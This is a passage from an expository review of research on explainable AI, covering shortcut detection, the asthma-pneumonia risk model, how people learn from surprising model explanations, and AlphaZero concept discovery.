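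Even these results depended on manual work and prior knowledge. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps in many ways and drew the groups by hand. They already knew what the shortcut was, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results. Heatmaps that looked sensible to people did not necessarily lead to better groups, and some of the best groups came from heatmaps that looked poor.

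SpRAy also found patterns that nobody had planted. It grouped some of the tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and sorted the blond and non-blond faces by background colour. The black bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so the model may well have learned it as another shortcut. The researchers had no labels to check this, and they counted both results as failures because SpRAy had missed the shortcut they were looking for. For someone not looking for a particular shortcut, the black bar might have been the most useful discovery.

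### Explanations that add the shortcut

Counterfactual explanations avoid part of the problem because they can add a shortcut to an image that lacked it. In one of Delzer and Bender's examples, an image generator changed a photograph just enough for the model to answer "smiling" instead of "not smiling". It did this by making the watermark bolder, and it left the mouth unchanged. A viewer can see that the person still isn't smiling, so they would not need to have thought of watermarks in advance.

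The researchers used such images to repair the models. A judge decided whether each altered image really showed the new class. If it didn't, the researchers added the image to the training data with its original label, which trained the model not to treat a bolder watermark as evidence of a smile. This raised accuracy on the balanced test for smiling from 51.3% to 79.6%, and the method was the best of five repair methods on six of the nine datasets.

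The judge was another model, trained on balanced data, so the experiment does not show how well people would do in that role. On one version of the tissue data, the method brought no improvement. The researchers couldn't work out why because they couldn't tell whether the altered cells looked right, though a pathologist might have been able to.

### How often does an odd explanation mean a fault?

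Once somebody does see an odd explanation, the false alarms become important. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that 10% of models are faulty, and that odd explanations appear for 80% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model with an odd explanation is faulty is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 0.23

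Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are faulty, and 80 of the faulty models and 270 of the 900 sound ones have odd explanations. Someone who rejected every model with an odd explanation would be wrong about three times out of four, because there are so many more sound models than faulty ones. Some of the 270 might even be relying on a valid feature that nobody had thought of.

A normal explanation is more reassuring in this example, since only 20 of the 650 models that look normal are faulty (3%). But this depends on the engineer inspecting inputs that contain the shortcut. Otherwise, faulty models might look odd no more often than sound ones, which is 30% of the time. The probability of a fault would then remain 10% whether the explanation looked normal or odd.

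An odd explanation is therefore a good reason to test a model, but not to discard it. Suppose a follow-up test of the models with odd explanations flags 90% of the faulty ones and only 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 72 faulty models and about 14 sound ones, so about 84% of the flagged models would be faulty.

### Testing a suspicion

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example of such a test for text. It studies models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. This makes "never" a possible shortcut, but it does not show that any model relies on it.

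To find out, a language model edits the text so that the suspicious pattern disappears but the meaning stays the same. For example, "The shop was open all day" contradicts "The shop never opened", and it still does if the second sentence becomes "The shop stayed shut". The researchers then measure how the edit changes the model's probability for the suspicious label:

change = probability after the edit − probability before the edit

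If the edit lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.95 to 0.60, the model was relying on "never". Under this test, a pattern counts as a real shortcut only if the average drop over many such edits is large enough and statistically significant.

They tested ten patterns on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training both on the same data. The edits confirmed nine patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which did not rely on some patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used. Suspecting those patterns from the data alone would therefore have been correct for BERT but wrong for RoBERTa. On a sentiment task, the edits confirmed none of the suspected patterns, and retraining the model to ignore them did not help.

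### Training models to give the expected explanation

One remedy that Bove and colleagues list for counterintuitive explanations is to change the model until its explanations agree with what experts know. This would remove the shortcut along with the surprise if the model then really used the features experts expect. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether a model changed this way does use those features.

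They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained models to recognise the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image, and in the strongest version it matched the label 95% of the time. To encourage human-like explanations, they added a penalty during training:

total loss = classification error + λ × explanation error

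The explanation error is larger when the heatmap falls outside the clothing, and λ sets the weight given to this error. A different approach used the outline of the clothing without using the heatmaps, and also trained the model on copies of the images that showed only the clothing.

The penalties made the explanations look better, raising the share of the heatmap that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the researchers assigned the shortcuts at random, so that they no longer predicted the label, the penalties raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These accuracy gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose λ by the accuracy on the same test images.

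The clothing-only images also produced the clearest change in what the models used. The researchers checked this by showing the models either the clothing without the shortcut or the shortcut without the clothing. The approach worked best for the coloured square and strongly predictive backgrounds, which the outline cuts away. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing.

In one case, the researchers combined all their methods to train a model on images with the coloured square, and compared it with a model trained on the same images in the ordinary way. The guided model was more accurate when the square no longer predicted the label, and its heatmaps fell more on the clothing. But its heatmaps were less faithful. When the researchers altered pixels in order of their supposed importance, the changes in the guided model's answers matched its heatmaps less closely than the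 changes in the ordinary model's answers matched its own. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the guidance shifts the explanation towards the clothing more than it shifts the model's behaviour. The ordinary model's heatmaps may have been more faithful because they highlighted the coloured square, which would have looked wrong to an engineer but accurately showed the fault.

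## Surprising features that turn out to be correct

Training a model until its explanations look right only makes sense if experts know which features are right, and sometimes they don't. One of the four causes of a surprising explanation is that the recipient's belief is wrong. Rejecting the model would then be a mistake, and the recipient would miss the chance to correct that belief.

### Why happy customers write about problems

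*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) studies models that label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. These models treat the word "problems" as evidence of a positive review, and in reviews of car products they treat "fit" as evidence of a negative one. Both associations make sense, even though they look like mistakes. Customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems" about products they like, and they rarely mention the fit of a car part unless it didn't fit.

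The researchers trained a logistic regression model for each of five product categories. Such a model gives every word a single coefficient and adds up the evidence:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the review is positive, b is a constant, c is a word's coefficient, and x is higher when the word is frequent in this review but rare in others. Qu and colleagues trained each model on 200,000 reviews with either one star or five, and all the models performed well on new reviews (F1 scores of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect). This matters because a word can look predictive by chance, especially when training data is sparse. For each category, they took the 200 words with the highest coefficients and the 200 with the lowest as the most predictive.

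The model scores each word separately, so it cannot score "no problems" as a phrase and instead attributes the phrase's effect to "problems". The surprise therefore comes partly from how this kind of model represents text. A model that processes whole phrases might use "problems" in a way people expect, but the study did not include one.

### Estimating which words will surprise people

To find the puzzling words without asking people about each one, Qu and colleagues used BART, an older language model that can estimate how likely one text is to follow from another. They used it to score each word from 0 (sounds negative) to 1 (sounds positive) in reviews of a given type of product. BART had no training examples for this task, which makes it zero-shot classification.

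The researchers classed "problems" as unintuitive because it scored below 0.2 even though it was one of the 200 most positive words. They did the same with "fit", which scored above 0.8 but was one of the most negative words. They also included predictive words with scores in between, which suggest neither sentiment.

They checked the method on 600 words, each judged by five people. A word's human score was the average of the five answers, with "positive" counted as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "negative" as 0. The correlation between BART's scores and the human ones was 0.91. The words ranged from obvious to puzzling, and the obvious ones make a high correlation easier to reach. Still, the result suggests that software could pick out surprising features automatically, which would help in building the abnormality filter that Lai and colleagues proposed. However, it would find what surprises an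 average reader, and a car mechanic, for example, may already know why "fit" is a negative sign.

### Three ways to explain a surprising word

In the main experiment, 300 people each considered four unintuitive words. For each word, they judged whether it pointed to a positive or negative review, listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the last question was always "yes", because the researchers had chosen only words whose removal made a model significantly worse.

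They tested three tools:

- Label distribution: a pie chart of how many training reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative.
- Training examples: 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word.
- Contextual patterns: up to five common phrases for each sentiment, with sample reviews.

To find the phrases, an algorithm starts with the word as it appears in a review and adds up to five neighbouring words on each side. It keeps the shortest phrase that BART classifies as expressing the review's sentiment with a probability above 0.8. It then selects the most frequent phrase, followed by other frequent phrases that differ in meaning from those already chosen. For "problems", the positive phrases included "without any problems" and the negative ones included "problems since".

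Participants were in six groups of 50. One had no tools, three had one tool each, and two had the pie chart together with either examples or phrases. People without tools chose the right sentiment 50% of the time. They chose the right sentiment and also accepted the word as strong evidence 25% of the time. Both figures are what random guessing would produce. The table shows where the other groups did significantly better:

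| Tools | Right sentiment | Right sentiment and accepted as evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Examples | No clear difference | Better | Better |
| Phrases | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.056) | Better |
| Pie chart and examples | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Pie chart and phrases | Better | Better | Better |

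People with only the pie chart did not find the system significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people with no tools did. Both combinations improved all three ratings. No tool made people more confident in their answers.

### Accepting a word without knowing why

The pie chart alone led people to accept surprising words but didn't help them say when a reviewer would use them. Qu and colleagues warn that such figures may make people assume a model is doing the right thing without understanding why.

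People who know the reason for a pattern can tell where it will stop working. "Minutes" is a positive word in reviews of car products, where customers write "5 minutes to install". In reviews of pet products it is negative, because customers complain about products that lasted only minutes. Someone who has seen only the pie chart for car products has no reason to expect the difference.

The experiment probably overstates how well people understood the words. A listed situation counted as valid if it concerned product reviews, included the word and matched the sentiment the participant had chosen, even if that choice was wrong. A person who thought "problems" was a negative word could write "I had problems with it" and get full credit. Most of the 3,447 answers were examples of the word in use. Only 56 considered why a reviewer would bother to mention something, as in "people don't tend to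 be happy if something just works". That reasoning is close to the researchers' own explanation of "fit".

A more serious limitation is that every word in the study was valid, so a tool that made people accept anything would have done well. The study therefore cannot show whether pie charts and phrases help people tell surprising but valid words from shortcuts. Testing that would have required some words that predicted the label only because of an accident in the training data.

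### What people make of highlights nobody explains

Qu and colleagues also worry that people who get no further explanation will invent a wrong one. They cite an experiment from *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) and say its participants made up incorrect explanations for randomly highlighted words.

In that experiment, 50 people each read 150 short sentences from reviews. The researchers had given the words random shades of red, though a darker shade supposedly meant that the word had mattered more to an AI judging the sentiment. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7.

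The study measured these ratings and did not ask for reasons, so the evidence that participants invented reasons comes from optional comments. One participant gave "it" a 7 in a sentence ending "took care of it". They wrote that the word was meaningless outside the phrase and concluded from its colour, which was random, that the AI must be judging "it" by itself. Another participant couldn't see why a full stop would matter and gave it only a 3, although it was red.

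Participants mostly read the highlights as intended, since shade had by far the largest effect on their ratings. But they also rated words expressing strong feelings higher than shade alone would explain, which suggests that they mixed in their own view of what matters. When Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with real highlights from integrated gradients, this effect did not reappear, but the effect of word length did. Word length also affected ratings in a German version with a fact-checking task. A word's length has nothing to do with its importance to a model, but a longer word has a larger coloured area. Using bar charts instead of highlights removed the effect of word length.

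People may learn nothing from a surprising feature if the explanation doesn't say why the model uses it. They may discount the feature because they wouldn't have used it themselves, or accept it and make up a false reason for it. For example, someone who sees "fit" highlighted as negative might decide that reviewers use the word sarcastically, and the highlight alone wouldn't show them that they were wrong.

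### Asthma and pneumonia

Learning the true reason for a surprising feature can also show that a model is unfit for use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was for hospitals to save money by admitting only high-risk patients and treating the others as outpatients.

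Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.) Another method produced rules that people could read, including the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

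The model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of that care.

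A hospital that followed the model's predictions would have sent asthmatic patients home, and so removed the care that had made their risk low. The model estimated one probability, and the hospital needed another:

- What the model estimated: P(death | asthma, with the usual care)
- What the hospital needed: P(death | asthma, if sent home)

In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 6% die, and 50 stay at home, where 26% die. In total, 57 + 13 = 70 patients die, or 7%, well below the 11% death rate among all the patients in the 2015 paper. If the hospital took 7% to mean low risk and sent all 1,000 home, 260 would die at the 26% rate, instead of 70.

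Testing the model on more patients would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the same care. A model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous might even have scored worse. None of the 46 features in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues analysed recorded whether a patient had gone to intensive care. An explanation built from those features could therefore show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics could explain why.

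The asthma feature meets all of Qu and colleagues' criteria because it is predictive, holds up on new data and is unintuitive. A pie chart of deaths among asthmatic patients would have made it look even more convincing. The difference is that labelling a patient as low risk changes the patient's treatment, whereas labelling a review as positive doesn't change what the customer thought of the product.

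### Is the asthma rule true?

Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, present the same rule as an example of how explanations can produce new knowledge, and write that it "turns out to be true". This is fair if the new knowledge is that aggressive treatment works. But asthma itself does not lower the risk, and a reader who remembered only that it does would have learned something dangerous.

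Caruana (2022) later argued that whether a model is correct depends on its use. The unrepaired pneumonia model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die given the care they normally receive, but it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### Repairing the model

The researchers rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression, although the regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma. They could correct the pattern in that model by changing one number. They could also have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, for instance, a network might have recommended sending them home.

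For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate score for each feature, plus a few scores for pairs of features, and displays each one as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC of 0.857 against 0.843). The total score converts into a probability of death:

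probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A patient of roughly average risk has a score of about −2.2, or a predicted risk of 10%. If asthma contributes −0.4, an otherwise average patient with asthma has a score of −2.6, or 7%. Deleting the asthma graph returns this patient's predicted risk to 10%, while a doctor who redraws the graph at +0.4 raises it to 14%. Deleting the graph is simpler, but the model then ignores any risk that asthma adds. The right positive value has to come from medical expertise, because the data mostly show outcomes for asthmatics who received intensive care.

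The new model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care and recommend investigating before changing the model.

Other surprises were harder to interpret. The predicted risk jumped slightly at age 67 and again at 86. The researchers suggest that the first jump may reflect changes in activity and health insurance after retirement, and that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They acknowledge that such details could be artefacts of the model. Training it on another sample of patients would help to show whether the jumps are real, but not what causes them. The asthma pattern, for example, was real and appeared in the rules, the logistic regression and the new model.

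## Learning a hidden rule from explanations

A doctor who sees a strange pattern in a pneumonia model can check it against what they know about hospitals. Someone new to a task has no such knowledge and may have to learn how the task works from the explanations themselves. Researchers can measure this learning by inventing a task with a hidden rule and testing how much of the rule people pick up.

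### Feeding aliens

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) recruited 100 people to play an online game as keepers of an alien zoo. Players started with ten aliens. In each of 12 rounds they chose a diet of up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank depending on the diet. After every second round, players saw their last two choices next to counterfactual explanations, which showed diets that would have worked better.

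The hidden rule was that more leaves of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only under one condition:

growth rate rises with plant 2 if (plant 4 = 1 or 2) or (plant 5 ≥ 4)

The game multiplied the size of the pack by a growth rate that ranged from 0 to 2. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect.

One group of players saw the closest counterfactual, which changes the player's choice as little as possible:

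closest = the x′ that minimises loss(h(x′), y*) + C × distance(x′, x)

Here x is the player's diet, x′ is an alternative, h(x′) is the growth the model predicts for it, and y* is the result the player wants. The loss is high when the prediction misses that result, and C sets how much the distance between the two diets counts. The other group saw what the researchers call a plausible counterfactual. It minimises the same sum, but x′ must belong to a set P of plausible diets:

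plausible = the x′ in P that minimises loss(h(x′), y*) + C × distance(x′, x)

In this experiment, P contained the diets in the model's training data. The researchers had deliberately left many possible diets out of that data, so the two methods often gave different answers. The following choice is an illustration:

| Diet | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 | Plant 4 | Plant 5 | Leaves changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
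| Player's choice | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | |
| Closest counterfactual | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plausible counterfactual | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The player has chosen too much of plant 4 and too little of plant 5, so the four leaves of plant 2 are wasted. Removing one leaf of plant 4 fixes this. Suppose the resulting diet is missing from the training data, and the nearest successful diet in the data also has one extra leaf each of plants 1 and 2. A player who sees the closest counterfactual learns immediately that plant 4 matters. A player who sees the plausible counterfactual can't tell which of the three changes helped, and the change to plant 1 did nothing.

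"Plausible" here means typical of the training data, not convincing or consistent with what a person believes. The players had no beliefs about alien diets, which a companion paper, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), describes as an advantage of the setting. The experiment therefore compares near alternatives with typical ones, and neither kind is expected or surprising.

### Bigger packs without better knowledge

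Kuhl and colleagues predicted that people would learn more from plausible counterfactuals, which show typical diets, than from the closest ones. After excluding 26 people, mostly for careless answers, they instead found that the 40 players who saw closest counterfactuals ended with larger packs than the 34 who saw plausible ones, although the difference was significant only in the last two rounds. One would expect a small but steady advantage to produce a late gap, because growth compounds. A pack of ten that grows by 10% a round reaches 31 after 12 rounds, while one that grows by 20% reaches 89.

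The groups were similar on every other measure. Both made their choices faster as the game went on, and most players in both groups agreed that the explanations had helped. When asked which plants mattered, players with closest counterfactuals classified 2.9 of the five correctly, compared with 3.2 for the other group and 2.5 expected from guessing. When asked which plants did not matter, both groups got about 3.1 or 3.2 right.

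The players with bigger packs could not describe the rule any better. Players can do well in this game by copying the last suggestion, and the study had no final test without feedback to show what they could do alone. The researchers suggest that small changes may be easier to take in, or that a near miss may motivate people to improve. Another possible reason, suggested by the feeding example, is that a small change makes it clearer which plant made the difference.

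### Lending money to strangers

Most people who receive an explanation already have beliefs about the task. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied how explanations change those beliefs and whether the changes last after the explanations are removed.

In their first study, 607 laypeople decided whether to lend ten units of money to a series of strangers. The lender received 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then decided about the original ten borrowers again without help. Some participants saw only the predictions, while others also saw LIME explanations of how each trait had contributed to them. Nobody found out during the study whether their decisions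 had been right.

The researchers used people's decisions to estimate how much weight they gave each trait. At the start, people relied most on agreeableness, but the explanations showed that it had almost no influence on the prediction. Seeing this reduced the weight they gave it by 45%, but they went back to relying on it once the explanations were gone.

The explanations also showed that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely. People already leaned towards both views, but in their final decisions the explanations still raised the weight they gave to competitiveness by 149% and to patience by 59%. Predictions without explanations had no significant lasting effect on the weight given to any trait.

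So people kept the expected lessons and dropped the surprising one. But the surprising lesson also told people to stop using a trait, while the expected ones told them to use a trait more. Giving up a habit may be harder than strengthening one, whether or not the advice is surprising.

The lasting lessons also made people's decisions worse:

| Share of decisions that earned the most | Alone, before | With AI | Alone, after |
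|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

While people had the AI's help, explanations worsened their decisions mostly for highly competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that such a borrower would repay, people with explanations refused the loan 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people with predictions only. The prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so people who marked the borrower down again for it counted the same trait twice. An explanation can agree with what someone believes and still lead them to a worse decision.

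### Property experts change their minds

The second study measured beliefs directly. Bauer and colleagues asked 153 German property professionals to price apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne that differed only in the city, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted Green. The experts priced eight apartments with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and Shapley values. Before and after this task, they used sliders to state how many euros per square metre they thought each feature added or subtracted.

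Experts who saw explanations changed their estimates by an average of €299 per feature. The other two groups changed theirs by about €165. The researchers describe each new belief as a mixture of the old belief and the explanation:

new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × explanation

They estimate that explanations received a weight (1 − a) of roughly 0.25. An expert who thought a balcony added €100 and then saw a value of €500 in the explanations would revise the estimate to 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 500 = €200.

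To test whether people take up explanations selectively, the researchers called an explanation confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's belief, and conflicting if it did not. The weights among the experts who saw explanations were:

| Experts' confidence in their belief | Conflicting explanation | Confirming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

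The difference was statistically significant overall and for beliefs held with high confidence, but not for those held with low confidence. Bauer and colleagues conclude that learning from explanations is subject to confirmation bias.

People may change their minds more after a surprising explanation than after an expected one, even if they give it less weight, because their beliefs are usually further from what it says. Suppose the explanation says that a balcony adds €250. An expert who already thought it added €200 is €50 away and moves by about 0.47 × 50 = €24. One who thought it reduced the price by €200 is €450 away and moves by about 0.30 × 450 = €135. Even with the lower weight for confident experts, the second expert would move by about €68. These calculations are simplified because they treat the estimates as exact weights.

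Discounting an explanation that conflicts with one's beliefs isn't necessarily irrational. An expert with good grounds for a belief can reasonably suspect that a conflicting explanation is unfaithful or comes from a faulty model, although Bauer and colleagues argue that an ideal reasoner would give confirming and conflicting explanations the same weight.

The comparison is also weakened because whether experts received confirming or conflicting explanations depended on their existing beliefs, not on random assignment, and experts with unusual beliefs may learn differently. The sign is also a crude measure of agreement. If the explanation showed +€50, an expert who guessed +€2,000 would count as confirmed, while one who guessed −€20 would count as contradicted despite being much closer.

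Finally, the experts priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern German city with a very different housing market. The explanations had shown that a high share of Green voters was associated with higher prices in Frankfurt and Cologne, and experts who had seen them applied this pattern to Chemnitz. For a district with few Green voters, they gave an average price of €3,140 per square metre, compared with €4,752 from experts who had worked without help. For districts with many Green voters, they gave higher prices than the others, though the evidence for this was weaker.

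### Explaining robots to oneself

People also learn by trying to explain things themselves. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) showed people eight drawings of robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape correctly classified six robots. Foot shape was a less obvious rule but worked for all eight, because glorps had pointed feet and drents had flat ones.

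In the first experiment, half of the 150 participants typed an explanation of why each robot might belong to its group, and the other half described the robots. Afterwards, 26 of the 75 explainers could state the foot rule, compared with six of the 75 describers. Describers mentioned feet more often than explainers did, so paying attention to the right feature was not enough to find the rule. However, describers were better at recognising most of the robots later. Williams and Lombrozo argue that a good explanation shows how a case fits a general pattern, and that people trying to explain something therefore look for the broadest pattern they can find.

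Their second experiment comes closer to testing surprise. Each of 240 participants focused on only two robots, which either fitted the body rule or broke it. Some explained these robots out loud, while others just said whatever they were thinking. The table shows how many in each group of 60 could state the foot rule:

| Robots | Explained | Thought aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted the body rule | 22 | 8 |
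| Broke the body rule | 26 | 8 |

Explaining made a large difference, but the choice of robots made only a small one. When the researchers instead counted the people who could sort new robots with unfamiliar feet, they found 30 among those who had explained the exceptions and 21 among those who had explained ordinary robots (p = 0.10). Average sorting accuracy did show a significant benefit from explaining exceptions. There is some evidence that surprising cases help people find a better rule, but people apparently have to explain them, not just look at them.

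The effect may have been small because everybody had a sheet showing all eight robots. Of the 27 people who explained only ordinary robots and whose answers the researchers recorded, 20 had noticed the exceptions anyway. Explaining may also help people think of more possible rules. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* separated thinking of a rule from judging it against the evidence, and found that explaining helped people think of one.

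### Stopping at the rule that makes sense

Prior knowledge affects which rule people find. In *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, Williams and Lombrozo (2013) used two groups of robots that either of two rules could separate perfectly. One rule was again whether the feet were pointed or flat, and the other was whether the left or right antenna was shorter. Half of the 407 students saw the groups labelled "glorp" and "drent", and the rest saw "outdoor" and "indoor". The second pair of labels gives a reason to consider the feet, since pointed feet might suit rough ground, but no reason to consider the antennas.

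Students either explained the groups or studied them freely, and then sorted new robots. The table shows how many relied on each rule:

| Names and task | Foot rule | Antenna rule |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up names, free study | 36% | 21% |
| Made-up names, explaining | 32% | 60% |
| Meaningful names, free study | 30% | 16% |
| Meaningful names, explaining | 61% | 30% |

Among students who explained, meaningful names roughly doubled use of the foot rule and halved use of the antenna rule, although the two rules were equally accurate. The names had no such effect on students who studied freely. Explaining seems to make people use what they already know to decide which pattern to pursue.

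Explainers were also no more likely than other students to discover both rules. Among those who had found one rule, explainers were less likely to have found the other. The same happened in a second experiment with 554 people online, where the robots followed four patterns and the comparison group wrote down their thoughts.

If engineers behave in the same way, they could miss a shortcut. Suppose an X-ray model relies on both the bones and a hospital tag. The bones give an engineer a true and sensible explanation of the model's predictions, so the engineer may stop looking before noticing the tag.

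### When the rule has exceptions

Searching for a broad pattern becomes a problem when the pattern is unreliable. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) asked 240 people to learn which of ten vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could memorise which name went with each colour. Most vehicles could also be classified by climate, since one group had cold-climate features such as heavy insulation and the other had warm-climate features such as being used on safaris.

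The climate rule always worked for half the participants. For the others, the researchers switched the climate features of two randomly chosen vehicles in each round, so only the colours were fully reliable. Participants practised for up to 15 rounds, either explaining why each vehicle belonged to its group or thinking aloud. With the unreliable rule, 52% of explainers never classified all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. With the reliable rule, explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was not significant.

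Explainers had learned the climate features better and the colours worse. In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Again, explaining increased errors when the patterns in age and personality had exceptions. People who explained made more mistakes about the exceptions than people who only expected to explain later, and still did in the fifth and last round.

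Williams and colleagues point out that ignoring exceptions can be sensible when the data is noisy. It is riskier when checking an AI model, because the cases that don't fit a simple pattern may be the model's faults. The same urge to find a pattern may also help explain why some people made up reasons for randomly highlighted words.

### What would isolate surprise

The robot and vehicle experiments seem to conflict on whether unexpected cases help. Explaining exceptions may have helped people find the foot rule for the robots, but with the vehicles it kept them looking for a pattern that did not hold. The difference is that only the robots had a better rule to find. A surprising case is useful if it leads people to a rule that covers it, but someone who has just seen the case cannot know whether such a rule exists.

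These experiments also tested surprising cases rather than surprising explanations. Participants had to produce the explanations themselves, whereas an AI system supplies them. Bauer and colleagues studied supplied explanations and measured experts' prior beliefs, but whether an explanation was surprising depended on the expert rather than on random assignment. The alien zoo experiment used random assignment, but its participants had no prior beliefs for the explanations to contradict. Chess grandmasters learning unfamiliar concepts from an AI do have strong beliefs, but that alone does not separate the effect of surprise from the effect of the concept's quality.

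A better experiment could combine parts of these designs. The outdoor and indoor robots provide two equally true rules, only one of which people find sensible. Researchers could ask people which features they expect to matter, randomly give them an explanation that points to the feet or the antennae, and later test them without it. The antenna explanation might teach more because fewer people would discover that rule on their own, or people might dismiss it because it makes no sense to them.

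Some participants would also need to see a false explanation, such as one based on the robots' colours, to test whether people can tell which explanations are true.

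## Teaching chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

In the robot-sorting and alien-feeding studies, people learned rules that researchers had made up. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four of the world's best chess players ideas that perhaps no human had had before. The ideas came from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without training on human games.

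Schut and colleagues call everything humans know about chess H and everything the machine has learned M. Most research on explaining AI looks inside a model for ideas people already have, so it stays where H and M overlap. McGrath and colleagues, for example, found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that AlphaZero's network encodes many familiar chess concepts. Schut and colleagues wanted to find M − H, what the machine has learned that humans don't know.

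Their best-known example comes from Go. In 2016 an earlier program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Anything people could learn from M − H would be surprising almost by definition, so this project is a hard test of whether surprising explanations help people learn.

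### Turning a plan into a concept

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero then plays the best move it found.

As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector v with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

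To find such vectors without human labels, they compare the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from the same search. If a concept is the reason for a plan, its score should be higher along the preferred line:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the list at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at move j. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, makes the vector sparse by setting most weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

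Suppose the network had only three activations. One move into the game, they are (5, 4, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 2, 1) in the worse one. After the next move, they are (3, 6, 1) and (4, 4, 1). Suppose also that the preferred line must score at least 1 point more each time, since otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities. The smallest vector that does this is (0, 0.5, 0), which gives scores of 2 against 1 and then 3 against 2. The first activation gets a weight of zero because it is higher in the preferred line after one move but lower after the next, and the third does because it is always the same in both lines.

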